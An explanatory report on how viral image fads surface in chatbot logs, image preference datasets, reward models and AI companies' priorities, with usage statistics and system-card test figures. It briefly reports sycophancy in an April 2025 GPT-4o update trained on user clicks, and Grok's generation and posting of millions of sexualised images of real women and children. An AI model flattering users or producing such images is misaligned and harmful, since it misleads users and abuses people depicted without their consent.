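Naous and colleagues wanted to train a model that imitates human users, but a sixth of their examples were copies of one text. They counted seven-word sequences in the opening messages, inspected the most frequent ones by hand and removed the near-duplicates, which left 384,336 conversations. The largest template could account for 86 percent of what they removed. *Would this change your answer?* describes a simpler rule, which groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. That rule would reduce the 145,547 requests based on the Midjourney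 template to five.

Both methods treat repetition as a fault, which makes sense for a model meant to imitate ordinary people. A team building a model to write good image prompts might keep more of the repetitive prompts, since each contains a different concept.

The Allen Institute also trains its own models, called Olmo, on WildChat. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the training mix for Olmo 3, in which WildChat supplies 14 percent of the examples for learning from sample replies (302,406 of about 2.1 million) and about 20 percent of the 150,000 pairs for learning from preferences. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing WildChat prompts and responses tagged as unsafe. That filter would not remove ordinary Midjourney requests, so how many reached the model depends on how the institute selected examples.

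For an earlier Olmo model, there is a direct check. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, classified a sample of 3,000 examples from its post-training data and found that only about 0.1 percent concerned Midjourney. (They also found traces of Midjourney prompt-writing inside Olmo, Qwen and Llama models, but they searched for them with transcripts partly from WildChat, which makes this weak evidence.)

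A small share of training examples may be enough to give a model a habit. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines why Olmo 3 keeps using the same words in its stories. The recurring vocabulary appeared in 3,053 stories, or 3.8 percent of the stories in its post-training data, for which WildChat was the largest source. The model wasn't retrained without those stories, so the study can't rule out another source for the habit. But a company probably shouldn't assume that a fad is harmless because it accounts for only 4 percent of the examples for some task.

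### New users on Claude

Companies' own statistics cover more typical users than WildChat does, but they don't include the requests themselves. Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports based on automatic classification of conversations with Claude. The January 2026 report covers November 2025 and, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), draws on about a million Claude.ai conversations and another million API transcripts.

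Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people were using Claude.ai for a wider range of things by February. By then, Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl, and many first-time users had joined.

| Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use | 35% | 42% | +7 points |
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% | −5 points |

The first row comes from PPC Land and the second from NeuronFeed, both reporting on the March edition. The changes are too large to be sampling noise in samples of about a million conversations.

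Newcomers were only part of the reason the personal share of conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent, because coding was also moving from Claude.ai to automated work through the API. If nobody new had joined and personal use had stayed constant, all other use would have had to shrink by about a quarter to produce that rise. If existing users had changed nothing and newcomers had asked only personal questions, newcomers would have had to account for about 11 percent of conversations. A mixture of the two seems likely.

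The new requests included questions about sports, the weather and products to buy. The value of the average task on Claude.ai, measured by the hourly wages of people who do such work, fell from $49.30 in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. PPC Land says Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to simple factual questions.

A portrait fad would also bring in casual users and raise personal use, but it would concentrate requests on one task, whereas Claude's ten most common tasks came to make up a smaller share of its use. A company can't tell from a rise in personal use alone whether its new users want one thing or many.

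### Daily and seasonal patterns in Copilot

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of its assistant Copilot, analysed 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025. GeekWire (2025) reported that Microsoft excluded business and school accounts and used classifiers to label each chat by topic and purpose.

Conversations about programming become more common on weekdays, gaming at weekends and religion late at night, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft's Copilot Usage Report Maps How AI Use Shifts*. A company looking for bursts of interest has to allow for these patterns, because a jump in gaming questions on a Saturday is normal. Topics also shifted more slowly over the year, with programming dominant in January and social topics rising later. CFA UK's *Microsoft's new research on Copilot usage* (2025) describes this as a move from early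 adopters to a broader public.

On phones, health was the leading topic of Copilot conversations at every hour and in every month, including March and April, when the trend for Ghibli-style images spread on ChatGPT. Copilot may still have had fads of its own, because a topic could rise from 2 to 10 percent of conversations for two weeks and fall back without ever overtaking health.

Hicke and Tomlinson used older Copilot data, from April to September 2024, that let them follow individual users. In a sample of 175,061 conversations, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. They also followed nearly 12,000 people over time and found that each person's habits changed very little, but people who joined later used Copilot differently. This is a *composition shift*, a change in who is using a system or what they ask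 for, with no change in any one person's tastes.

Deming, by contrast, traced most of the growth in ChatGPT's non-work messages to existing users who changed what they asked for. Both studies may be right, because Hicke and Tomlinson followed each person for at most six months, and ChatGPT gained a much better image generator during the period Deming studied.

If users' habits are as fixed as they were in the Copilot study, most people who join to make a portrait will probably keep making pictures or leave. Google's Woodward said that many of Gemini's new users went on to other uses, but he gave no figures. Neither the Copilot nor the ChatGPT study followed people who had joined because of a fad.

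### What this says about private data

Figures from WildChat don't transfer well to a big consumer chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat's users with Copilot's. Among people active on no more than ten days, creative writing made up 21.6 percent of conversations in WildChat and 3.5 percent in Copilot, programming 14.5 and 5.1 percent, and travel 0.6 and 3.2 percent. WildChat users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones, but a portrait fad attracts many people who rarely use a chatbot.

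Automated requests probably also make up a larger share of WildChat than of typical consumer data. OpenAI and Anthropic sell API access separately, so many of the templated requests found in WildChat would normally be in a different dataset. Because their users have accounts, these companies can also tell much more reliably than anyone relying on scrambled IP addresses whether 100,000 people each pasted a prompt once or one person pasted it 100,000 times.

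Outsiders can't track short fads using what AI companies publish. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), a blog post about the Copilot study, explains that Microsoft's system keeps only a summary of each conversation. A summary might record that someone wanted a retro portrait, but it wouldn't show that half a million people had used identical words. Anthropic now samples enough conversations to see changes from hour to hour, according to its June 2026 report, but the data it shares are monthly, like those in OpenAI Signals, so outsiders would hardly notice a fad that lasted a weekend.

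## What image preference datasets contain and what models learn from them

Unlike WildChat and similar logs, which record what people asked for, image preference datasets record which picture they liked. The best-known public ones date from 2023, two years before the Ghibli portraits, so they contain no record of that fad. But researchers have used them to test a more basic question: how much the choices in a dataset change what an image generator produces.

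### From a choice to a tuned generator

Suppose someone asks for an astronaut in a rose garden, gets two pictures and picks the one on the left. A developer with enough records of such choices can train a reward model much as they would for chatbot replies, except that it scores a picture together with its prompt.

The reward model can then filter the generator's output, so that the user sees only the highest-scoring of several pictures. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) tested this with PickScore, a reward model trained on choices from the project's own website. Human raters preferred the selected pictures to the generator's ordinary output 71 percent of the time. PickScore often favoured more polished pictures than an untuned model did, and these sometimes followed the prompt less closely.

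Making several pictures for every request takes a lot of computation, so developers also change the generator itself. Most generators in this research are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps to produce a picture. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that, in a 40-step process, a reward model scores every picture badly up to about step 15 and clearly distinguishes good ones from bad only from about step 30. Their method therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, has the generator predict the finished picture, and scores the prediction. It then works backwards through the generator to find small parameter changes that would raise the score. The method also includes some ordinary training to limit overfitting.

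*Direct preference optimisation* does without a reward model. Training makes the chosen picture more probable and the rejected one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the original generator. If the probability of the chosen picture has changed by a factor *a* and that of the rejected one by a factor *b*, the predicted chance that a person would make that choice is

a^β / (a^β + b^β).

With β = 1, doubling one probability and halving the other gives 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80 percent. A larger β means that smaller changes are enough to match people's choices, which keeps the generator closer to the original. (Diffusion models don't give these probabilities directly, so developers estimate them from how well the generator restores each picture after they add noise to it.)

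With either method, the generator gets feedback only on the kinds of pictures that people compared. If every pair shows portraits, the data contain no direct evidence about what makes a good picture of a bridge.

### How researchers gathered the choices

Kirstain and colleagues recruited users on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Each user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. A new picture then replaced the rejected one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. On average, each prompt had about 15 choices and each user made about 150.

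These visitors judged pictures of their own ideas, and outsiders found their choices hard to predict. Friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68 percent, compared with 57 percent for random guessing. Outsiders would presumably do worse with selfies, because they can't tell whether a portrait looks like the person who asked for it.

Xu and colleagues instead hired annotators through a data-labelling company. They took varied prompts from *DiffusionDB* (2022), a public collection of requests to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The annotators rated how well each picture matched its prompt, how realistic it was and whether it was harmless, and then ranked the four to nine pictures for each prompt. Annotators agreed with each other on only 65 percent of picture pairs.

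The third family of datasets belongs to a series of reward models called HPS. *Human Preference Score* (2023) took its choices from a Discord server where people shared Stable Diffusion pictures. The second version used hired annotators and was about 30 times as large. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the first version's figures for the second. The third version, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), includes real photographs and pictures from newer generators.

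| Dataset | Who chose | Prompts | Choices or compared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS version 1 (2023) | Discord users | Over 25,000 | 25,205 |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 6,394 website users | 66,798 | 968,965 |
| ImageReward (2023) | Hired annotators | 8,878 | 136,892 |
| HPS version 2 (2023) | Hired annotators | About 103,700 | 798,000 |
| HPS version 3 (2025) | Annotators and Midjourney users | More than 103,700 | 1.17 million |

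Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in most of version 3. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Slightly more than half were women, and 89 percent were aged 18 to 40. Of the annotated pairs, Ma and colleagues trained their reward model only on those with very high agreement. This makes the data more consistent but removes the cases where people's tastes differ.

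The new dataset has not fully replaced the old ones. Of the 1.52 million pairs that Ma and colleagues trained on, 47 percent came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPS version 2. *FestDPO* (September 2026) still uses 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's second release. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) acknowledges that this release contains sexual prompts but trains on it for a fair comparison with earlier methods. If a fad got into a standard dataset, researchers who reuse the dataset for comparison could keep training models on that fad for years.

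Companies with popular products can use their own users' ratings and, for models they test on LMArena, a share of the votes there, so they don't depend on these datasets.

### What is in them

It's hard to say what share of the pictures are portraits. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, searched two datasets for people doing any of 42 everyday activities, such as baking, running or reading. They found 28,783 usable comparisons in HPS version 2 and 14,958 in Pick-a-Pic, less than 4 percent of each dataset. But people in portraits are mostly not doing anything, so the search would have missed many portraits.

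Ma and colleagues controlled the mix of subjects more deliberately. They sorted prompts into 12 categories, including characters, animals and food, and kept the proportions close to those in JourneyDB, a collection of requests to Midjourney. A sudden fashion for one subject would therefore have had little effect on the mix, but so would a lasting change in what people want.

In the older datasets, the same prompt often had more than 100 pictures. In version 3, no prompt has more than 50. During training, Kirstain and colleagues gave each choice less weight the more often its prompt appeared, so a prompt with 500 choices counted about as much as one with 5. This works well against exact copies, but if 10,000 people paste the same portrait prompt and each changes a word, the method treats the results as 10,000 different prompts.

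A few users can also supply many of the choices. Pick-a-Pic limited each person to 1,000 interactions, though its creators sometimes raised the limit. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) had enough choices from 631 of the heaviest users to build a taste profile for each, after setting aside 50 choices per person for testing.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, another widely used scorer, depended on ratings from far fewer people. A German schoolteacher built it in 2022, and it rates how good a picture looks, regardless of the prompt. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces those ratings to three sources. In one, 294 AI enthusiasts rated generated pictures, and the 50 most active gave 87.4 percent of the ratings. Another, a set of logos, had 18 raters.

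Sexual content is better documented than portraits, though without a reliable estimate of its share. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examined the pictures users chose in ten random samples of 1,000 Pick-a-Pic records. Pictures of women often contained nudity or lingerie, even for prompts as innocuous as "Japanese redhead woman". Choosing a picture shows only that the user preferred it to another, so it doesn't prove that the user wanted nudity. The audit also found child sexual abuse material, and the dataset's creators took the collection offline after the auditors reported it.

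*Stylebreeder* (2024) found substantial amounts of possibly sexual or otherwise unsuitable content in several collections of AI-generated images, including DiffusionDB, but it relied on automatic detectors. When the DiffusionDB team checked an image detector by hand, only about 32 percent of the images it had flagged were unsuitable.

### Attractive faces get higher scores

Portraits are a special problem for preference data because people find it hard to judge a picture of a face separately from the face itself. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-made, but two in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared the rankings of these two photographs, which should have been of similar technical quality. Participants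 tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their "aesthetic preference".

One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures. Some may have given a face a high rating because they had just placed it first.

Reward models have a similar bias toward attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues used an image editor to vary 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 faces. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of four of the five reward models trained on human choices, including PickScore (0.64) and the latest version of HPS (0.52). Several of these reward models were built from CLIP, an image-and-text model that showed no such pattern, so the bias probably came from the human choices. The editor may have changed other things about the faces, but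 the latest HPS model's scores still had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on real, unedited photographs.

ImageReward had the weakest link, at 0.30. Mannering and colleagues suggest this is partly because its annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. That would fit their experiment on wording, but the reason could instead be that ImageReward started from a different model, BLIP.

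In one comparison, four reward models scored a visibly flawed image of an attractive face, made with a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, higher than an image of an unattractive face made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released in 2026.

Mannering and colleagues tested how this affects generated pictures by asking several generators for "a photo of an unattractive face". They left the generators unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score from the reward model, HPS version 2.1. Another model rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1, and the average for the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In a smaller test with 300 faces and three different prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and most of those that changed age group became younger. A classifier labeled all 300 faces as white both before and after, so this test can't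 show whether the reward model lightens skin.

Two generators retrained on reward scores also produced more attractive faces, and the range of attractiveness narrowed. Part of the narrowing occurred because many faces had reached the top of the scale.

Users who click a thumbs-up button aren't told to judge technical quality, so ratings from a portrait fad could carry much of this bias. A fad would also increase the share of ratings that concern faces. But the bias might be weaker than in Mannering and colleagues' experiment, where participants judged strangers, because people rating their own portraits may care more about whether the picture looks like them.

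### Dataset, raters or base generator

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants judged that 86.5 percent of the people in generated images had one of the three lightest skin types on a six-point scale, and that 74 percent were aged 18 to 34. The original training data could have produced this skew without any tuning on human choices, so the result doesn't show that preference data caused it.

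Cai and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause. They tuned copies of one video generator with different reward models, then asked each for videos of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, without specifying whether the person was a man or a woman. Converted from the paper's scores, the results were:

| Reward model used for tuning | Share of videos showing men |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
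| HPS version 2.0 | 96% |
| HPS version 2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| Custom model, with men always preferred | 98% |
| Custom model, with women always preferred | 65% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that the recorded choices matter. Cai and colleagues created 2.94 million pairs of pictures, with a man in one picture and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing in the other. They trained one reward model with the man always marked as preferred and another with the woman always marked as preferred. Although the pictures were the same, the share of men in the resulting videos differed by more than 30 percentage points.

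The base generator mattered too. It still showed men about two-thirds of the time after tuning with a reward model trained on these pairs, in which women always won. A real dataset would rarely be so one-sided, so this experiment shows that preference choices can change a generator's output, but not how much a typical skew would change it.

The evidence from the real datasets is weaker. In HPS version 2, annotators favoured men in 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users favoured women in 11 of 18, but 18 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a quarter of the time. PickScore also favoured women only slightly more than CLIP did before it was trained on these choices. The Pick-a-Pic choices may therefore explain little of the fall from 90 to 69 percent. Tuning the generator with CLIP alone would have helped settle this, but Cai and colleagues don't report such a test.

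When the videos didn't specify ethnicity, tuning with HPS version 2.1 raised the share showing White people from about 89 to 93 percent, based on converting the paper's overrepresentation scores back into shares. The score for White overrepresentation still fell, because it compares each group's share with an even split among the groups that appeared at all, and only two groups remained after tuning. Version 2.0 and PickScore made little difference, with White people making up 87 and 88 percent of the videos, respectively.

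In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much larger shifts in still images. They searched for starting noise that made a generator produce, for example, an Asian woman from just the prompt "a photo of a doctor". Then they adjusted the noise to raise a reward model's score and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. The share of non-White people who became White was 89 percent with HPS, 76 percent with ImageReward and 36 percent with CLIP.

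CLIP wasn't trained on preference data, so human choices can't be the only cause. The generators also tend to produce White people when a prompt doesn't mention race, and adjusting carefully chosen noise may partly return the images to that default. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the noise to lower the scores instead, more people kept their original appearance, which suggests that the reward models also contributed to the change.

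The same study found that PickScore made pictures more sexual, especially those of women. The share that a classifier flagged as unsuitable rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for those of men. That fits the earlier audit of Pick-a-Pic, but the researchers didn't retrain PickScore without the sexual pictures to see whether the effect disappeared.

The two studies also had different results for HPS. It ranked pictures of White people highest in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, but neither version Cai and colleagues tested favoured White people. The studies used different pictures and prompts, which can apparently matter as much as the reward model.

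Developers can correct some of these biases afterwards. Mannering and colleagues estimated how attractive each generated face was and adjusted its reward score to weaken the link between the two. For pictures from one recent version of Stable Diffusion, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. However, the correction depends on a model that predicts attractiveness, and that model reflects the tastes of the people who rated its training data.

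### Portraits that come back through the web

Portraits that people post publicly can also end up in training sets without anyone rating them, and outsiders can easily collect them. *TWIGMA* (2023), for example, gathered 800,000 AI-made images posted on Twitter between January 2021 and March 2023, along with the tweets and other details. Researchers can use the collection to track how the images' subjects changed as new generators appeared, but it stops two years before the Ghibli wave.

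Version 3 of the HPS dataset includes 331,955 pictures that Midjourney users made on Discord, and it uses their selections directly as preference labels. People who were choosing pictures for themselves thus helped train a reward model that has no connection to Midjourney.

Ma and colleagues also collected around 5 million pictures from the internet. They describe these as predominantly authentic photographs, so an unknown number may be AI-made.

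The Ghibli wave gives an idea of how large the AI-made share could become. LAION-5B, a public dataset of scraped images from 2022, has 5.86 billion captioned pictures. People made 700 million images in ChatGPT in roughly the first week of the trend, which is equal to 12 percent of that total. Most never reached a public page. If one in a hundred did, that would be 7 million pictures, or about 0.1 percent of LAION-5B's size.

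Filtering can turn a small share of the available pictures into a much larger share of the training data. Developers often train on only the best-looking pictures, and the makers of early Stable Diffusion models selected theirs with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Only about 625,000 pictures from LAION-5B are in its top category. Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor favours realistic portraits, landscapes and city views, and that pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to reach the top category. In a collection of mostly modern art, about 5 percent of the portraits reached it. At the same rate, 7 million public Ghibli portraits would add about 350,000 pictures to the 625,000 already there.

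This example is deliberately unfavourable. Cartoon portraits may score lower than painted ones, removing duplicates would help, and developers now say little about how they filter. But the example shows why a low share of AI pictures in the raw data isn't necessarily reassuring.

### When models train on the output of other models

Training on AI-made pictures can also cause *model collapse*, in which each new model produces less varied or less accurate pictures than the last. The risk is greatest when each model trains only on the previous model's output.

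Suppose a developer trains an image generator on 10,000 pictures, one of which is in a rare style, and the generator learns the proportions of styles perfectly. It then makes 10,000 new pictures to train its successor. The chance that none of them is in the rare style is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. If none is, the successor and all later models will have no examples of the style. A style that makes up 10 percent of the pictures has almost no chance of disappearing this way. Rare content therefore disappears first, even if no model makes a mistake. Real models also make mistakes, which later models can learn.

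Keeping the original 10,000 pictures in every training set prevents this loss, because the rare example is always there. Its share shrinks as AI-made pictures accumulate, but new photographs and drawings can offset that. Developers who add to their older data are therefore much safer than those who replace it with this year's web data.

Portrait fads differ from this example because people tend to post the pictures they like best rather than a random selection of what they generate. If those are also the most flattering, a model trained on them could learn the same preference for attractive faces as a model tuned on ratings. Keeping the original data in the training set would weaken this effect but not remove it.

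## How the fads changed what companies test and build

A fad can affect later models even if none of its pictures ends up in a training set. A company has limited chips and engineers, and may move them from other work to whatever has become popular. It may also learn from the fad what it should have been testing. Some evidence of both comes from OpenAI's image wave of 2025, its "code red" that December, and the flood of sexualised pictures on the social network X around New Year 2026.

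### Chips borrowed from research

When OpenAI limited image generation during the Ghibli wave, Altman said free users would soon get three pictures a day (Fortune, 2025). In May he said the company had gone further, slowing down some features and borrowing computing capacity from research (Okemwa, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*).

This is the most direct evidence that a portrait fad took resources from other work. How much it slowed research depends on how many chips OpenAI moved and for how long. If its researchers lost a tenth of their chips for two weeks, they lost about 0.4 percent of a year's computing, which would delay a few experiments. Losing half for three months would be 12.5 percent, which could delay a model.

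Altman blamed a chip shortage and said OpenAI could handle such surges if it had enough chips. That is probably true, but he also had a reason to say it, because he wanted to buy many more.

### The "code red" of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), citing The Information, lists image generation among the priorities, along with personalisation, speed and reliability. OpenAI delayed its work on advertising, shopping agents and a proactive assistant called Pulse.

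Sam Altman wanted OpenAI to pause side projects for eight weeks, including its work on viral video with the generator Sora, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's (2025) Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. His memo therefore favoured ChatGPT, including its image generation, over OpenAI's other consumer products.

Google's figurine craze was only part of the reason for the alarm. The Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traces Google's rapid gains to Nano Banana and mentions a milder "code orange" at OpenAI in October. But Google's new Gemini 3 model had also overtaken OpenAI's on LMArena in November, and Anthropic had edged ahead among business customers. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, suggest that Gemini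 3's performance worried Altman most. He would probably have written a similar memo without the figurines, though it might not have put image generation near the top.

OpenAI had declared code reds before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described them as a way to focus on one topic.

Both models that OpenAI released that month were under way before the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that GPT-5.2, a new text model, had been in the works for months. She told reporters that its timing wasn't directly related to the code red, though the additional resources had helped. According to *OpenAI continues on its ‘code red’ warpath with new image generation model*, OpenAI had planned a new image generator for early January but brought it forward to December 16 because of the code red.

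### The order to make better use of clicks

The memo may have mattered more for how OpenAI trains its models than for what the company released that winter. In it, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to achieve goals such as reaching the top of LMArena.

Schechner and colleagues report that ChatGPT shows people two replies side by side millions of times a day and records which one they prefer. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. If users answered only a million of these comparisons a day, OpenAI would collect almost as many choices daily as the entire third version of the HPS dataset contains.

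Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on such choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put one on LMArena anonymously, it did far better than expected. Training on user signals also increased ChatGPT's daily users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, and the sycophantic update of April 2025 proved them right.

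OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. This is compatible with the memo, because a company can use a signal more while checking its effects more carefully. But Altman asked for more use of clicks seven months after clicks had helped cause OpenAI's best-known training failure, and his example of success was a ranking based on more clicks.

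LMArena was also an awkward target that winter because its voters may have changed. If visitors who came for Nano Banana stayed and voted on written replies, a company trying to top the text ranking would be tuning its model partly to the preferences of people a rival's fad had brought in. LMArena's filter removes misplaced image requests, but the newcomers could still vote on other replies. Nobody has published how many of them stayed.

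### An image generator with fads built in

OpenAI's December 2025 image generator shows the influence of the fads more clearly than the memo does. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), the company promised more precise edits that keep people's appearance consistent, which portraits need. It also added a separate images page that offered dozens of preset filters and prompts, "updated regularly to reflect emerging trends". People could now join a fad without copying anyone's prompt. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI releases new image model* that Simo presented the trending prompts as a source of inspiration.

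ChatGPT Images 2.5, a 2026 version, added templates and shared prompts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. (The card dates from September 2026, when the 1980s portraits were spreading. This makes it harder to tell how much of that month's rise in image requests was due to the fad and how much to the new generator.)

Presets, like the prompts that Google suggested to Indian users, can create some of the demand that then appears in usage statistics. But OpenAI can easily record which requests came from a preset, whereas it has to guess which ones used prompts copied from Instagram. Presets could therefore make a burst of requests larger but also easier to remove from a dataset.

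OpenAI evaluated the December generator partly by rerunning many of the examples from its March 2025 launch. It had chosen those examples before it could know how the public would use the generator, so the fad didn't shape this test. OpenAI reported clear improvement and some remaining flaws but didn't give a score for how well the generator preserves a face.

The Images 2.5 card also contains the clearest statement so far about training. OpenAI lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the data for the new image models. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this includes uploaded photographs, let alone portraits from a fad, but the statement is about the data for particular models, not just what its policies permit.

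### Sexualised images on Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so two outside organisations were able to count them. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Gemini.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
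|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| All images Grok posted | Over 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Who is included | Women | Women, men and children |

The first column comes from The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The second estimate comes from a British nonprofit that took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from December 29 to January 9, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that the nonprofit analysed the sample with the help of AI and counted 12,995 pictures as sexualised. Scaling that share to all 4.6 million pictures gives 3 million.

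The estimates are closer than they look because the nonprofit's total included almost 2 million images of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and the Times deliberately counted conservatively. With a sample of 20,000, random error would change the 65 percent by less than one percentage point, but mistakes by the AI system or a different definition of "sexualised" could change it much more.

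The nonprofit also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is less precise because it is based on only about 100 pictures, 0.5 percent of the sample. Given random error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and age can also be hard to judge from a picture.

Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the nonprofit did not assess whether the people pictured had consented, so the total is not a count of victims. Some people may have asked for the pictures of themselves, and one woman may appear in dozens that strangers requested. The harm to her began as soon as Grok posted a picture, because other people could see and copy it before she knew it existed.

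In January, X and xAI limited the image tools to paying users, added technical barriers and blocked the feature in places where such pictures are illegal. They also banned edits that put real people into revealing clothing. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still produced such pictures after X's restrictions of January 14. Regulators became involved, and the case reached the US Congress, where the Times article became part of the House record for February 4.

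The people in these photographs would have little control over whether companies train on the images. OpenAI's and Google's training settings apply to the account that sends a request. If xAI's settings work the same way, a woman whose photograph a stranger uploaded could not use her own setting to keep that request out of training. The pictures were also public, so other companies could have collected them when scraping the web.

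The Grok case is the best argument against treating popularity as evidence of what a company should provide. Requests for sexualised pictures of real people were extremely common. A reward model trained on the satisfaction of the users making those requests would have learned to give high scores to pictures that abused the people in them, because those people had no say in the ratings.

The danger was known before people made millions of requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published nine months earlier, warned that an image generator could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. It described safeguards against sexual deepfakes and gave test results for erotic content.

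### Photographs in OpenAI's safety tests

A *system card* is a company's report on a model's risks, safeguards and test results. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card on March 25, 2025, the day the Ghibli wave began, so it shows what the company thought worth testing before the fad.

OpenAI let people make pictures of adult public figures who hadn't opted out, but it blocked requests for the style of a living artist. The section on artists in OpenAI's system card doesn't mention film studios, and people began imitating one studio's style within hours.

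The rules were stricter for children. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits of realistic photographs of children, though a second passage in the card seems to forbid only realistic results, which would allow cartoons. A classifier checked each upload for children. OpenAI designed it to label any picture showing both an adult and a child "photorealistic child", so many family photographs would have counted as pictures of children.

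In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97 percent of the children, and 80 percent of the pictures it labelled as showing a child were labelled correctly. It recognised only 78 percent of the adults. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, which is sensible but means that many adults are wrongly flagged during a portrait fad. The test set contained more children than adults. Suppose instead that people upload 10,000 photographs of adults and 1,000 of children, and that the classifier mistakes 20 percent of the adults for children, which is compatible with the published results. It would flag 970 children and 2,000 adults, so two-thirds of the flagged pictures would show adults, presumably mostly young-looking ones.

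OpenAI also tested the whole system, with all its safeguards on, using three sets of requests:

| Test requests for GPT-4o | Unsafe pictures produced | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers trying to break the rules | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated by a model to test the rules | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The last set was meant to resemble real requests, and it was where the most unsafe pictures got through. But it consisted of text prompts. People would soon use the new generator hundreds of millions of times to make pictures from uploaded photographs, its best-known use, and even OpenAI's most realistic test did not cover this.

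In launch week, OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in the essay *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that staff always discover uses they had not imagined. She expected to change the rules in response to real use, but wanted to "play it safe" with minors from the start. Later rule changes therefore don't show that the fad caught the company unprepared. OpenAI was more cautious with Sora 2 that September. It restricted uploads that showed a realistic person and banned video uploads during the initial release, according to the *Sora 2 system card*.

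By April 2026, the emphasis had shifted to more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) names as the main new risk. In its standard mode, the generator produced 685 forbidden pictures from 3,112 requests designed to elicit them. The safeguards caught all but 27, so an unsafe picture got through for 0.9 percent of the requests.

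That looks much better than the GPT-4o results, but the figures aren't comparable because OpenAI used different requests. The later Images 2.5 card lists an unsafe share of 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, nearly twice the earlier figure, although the generator should be the same.

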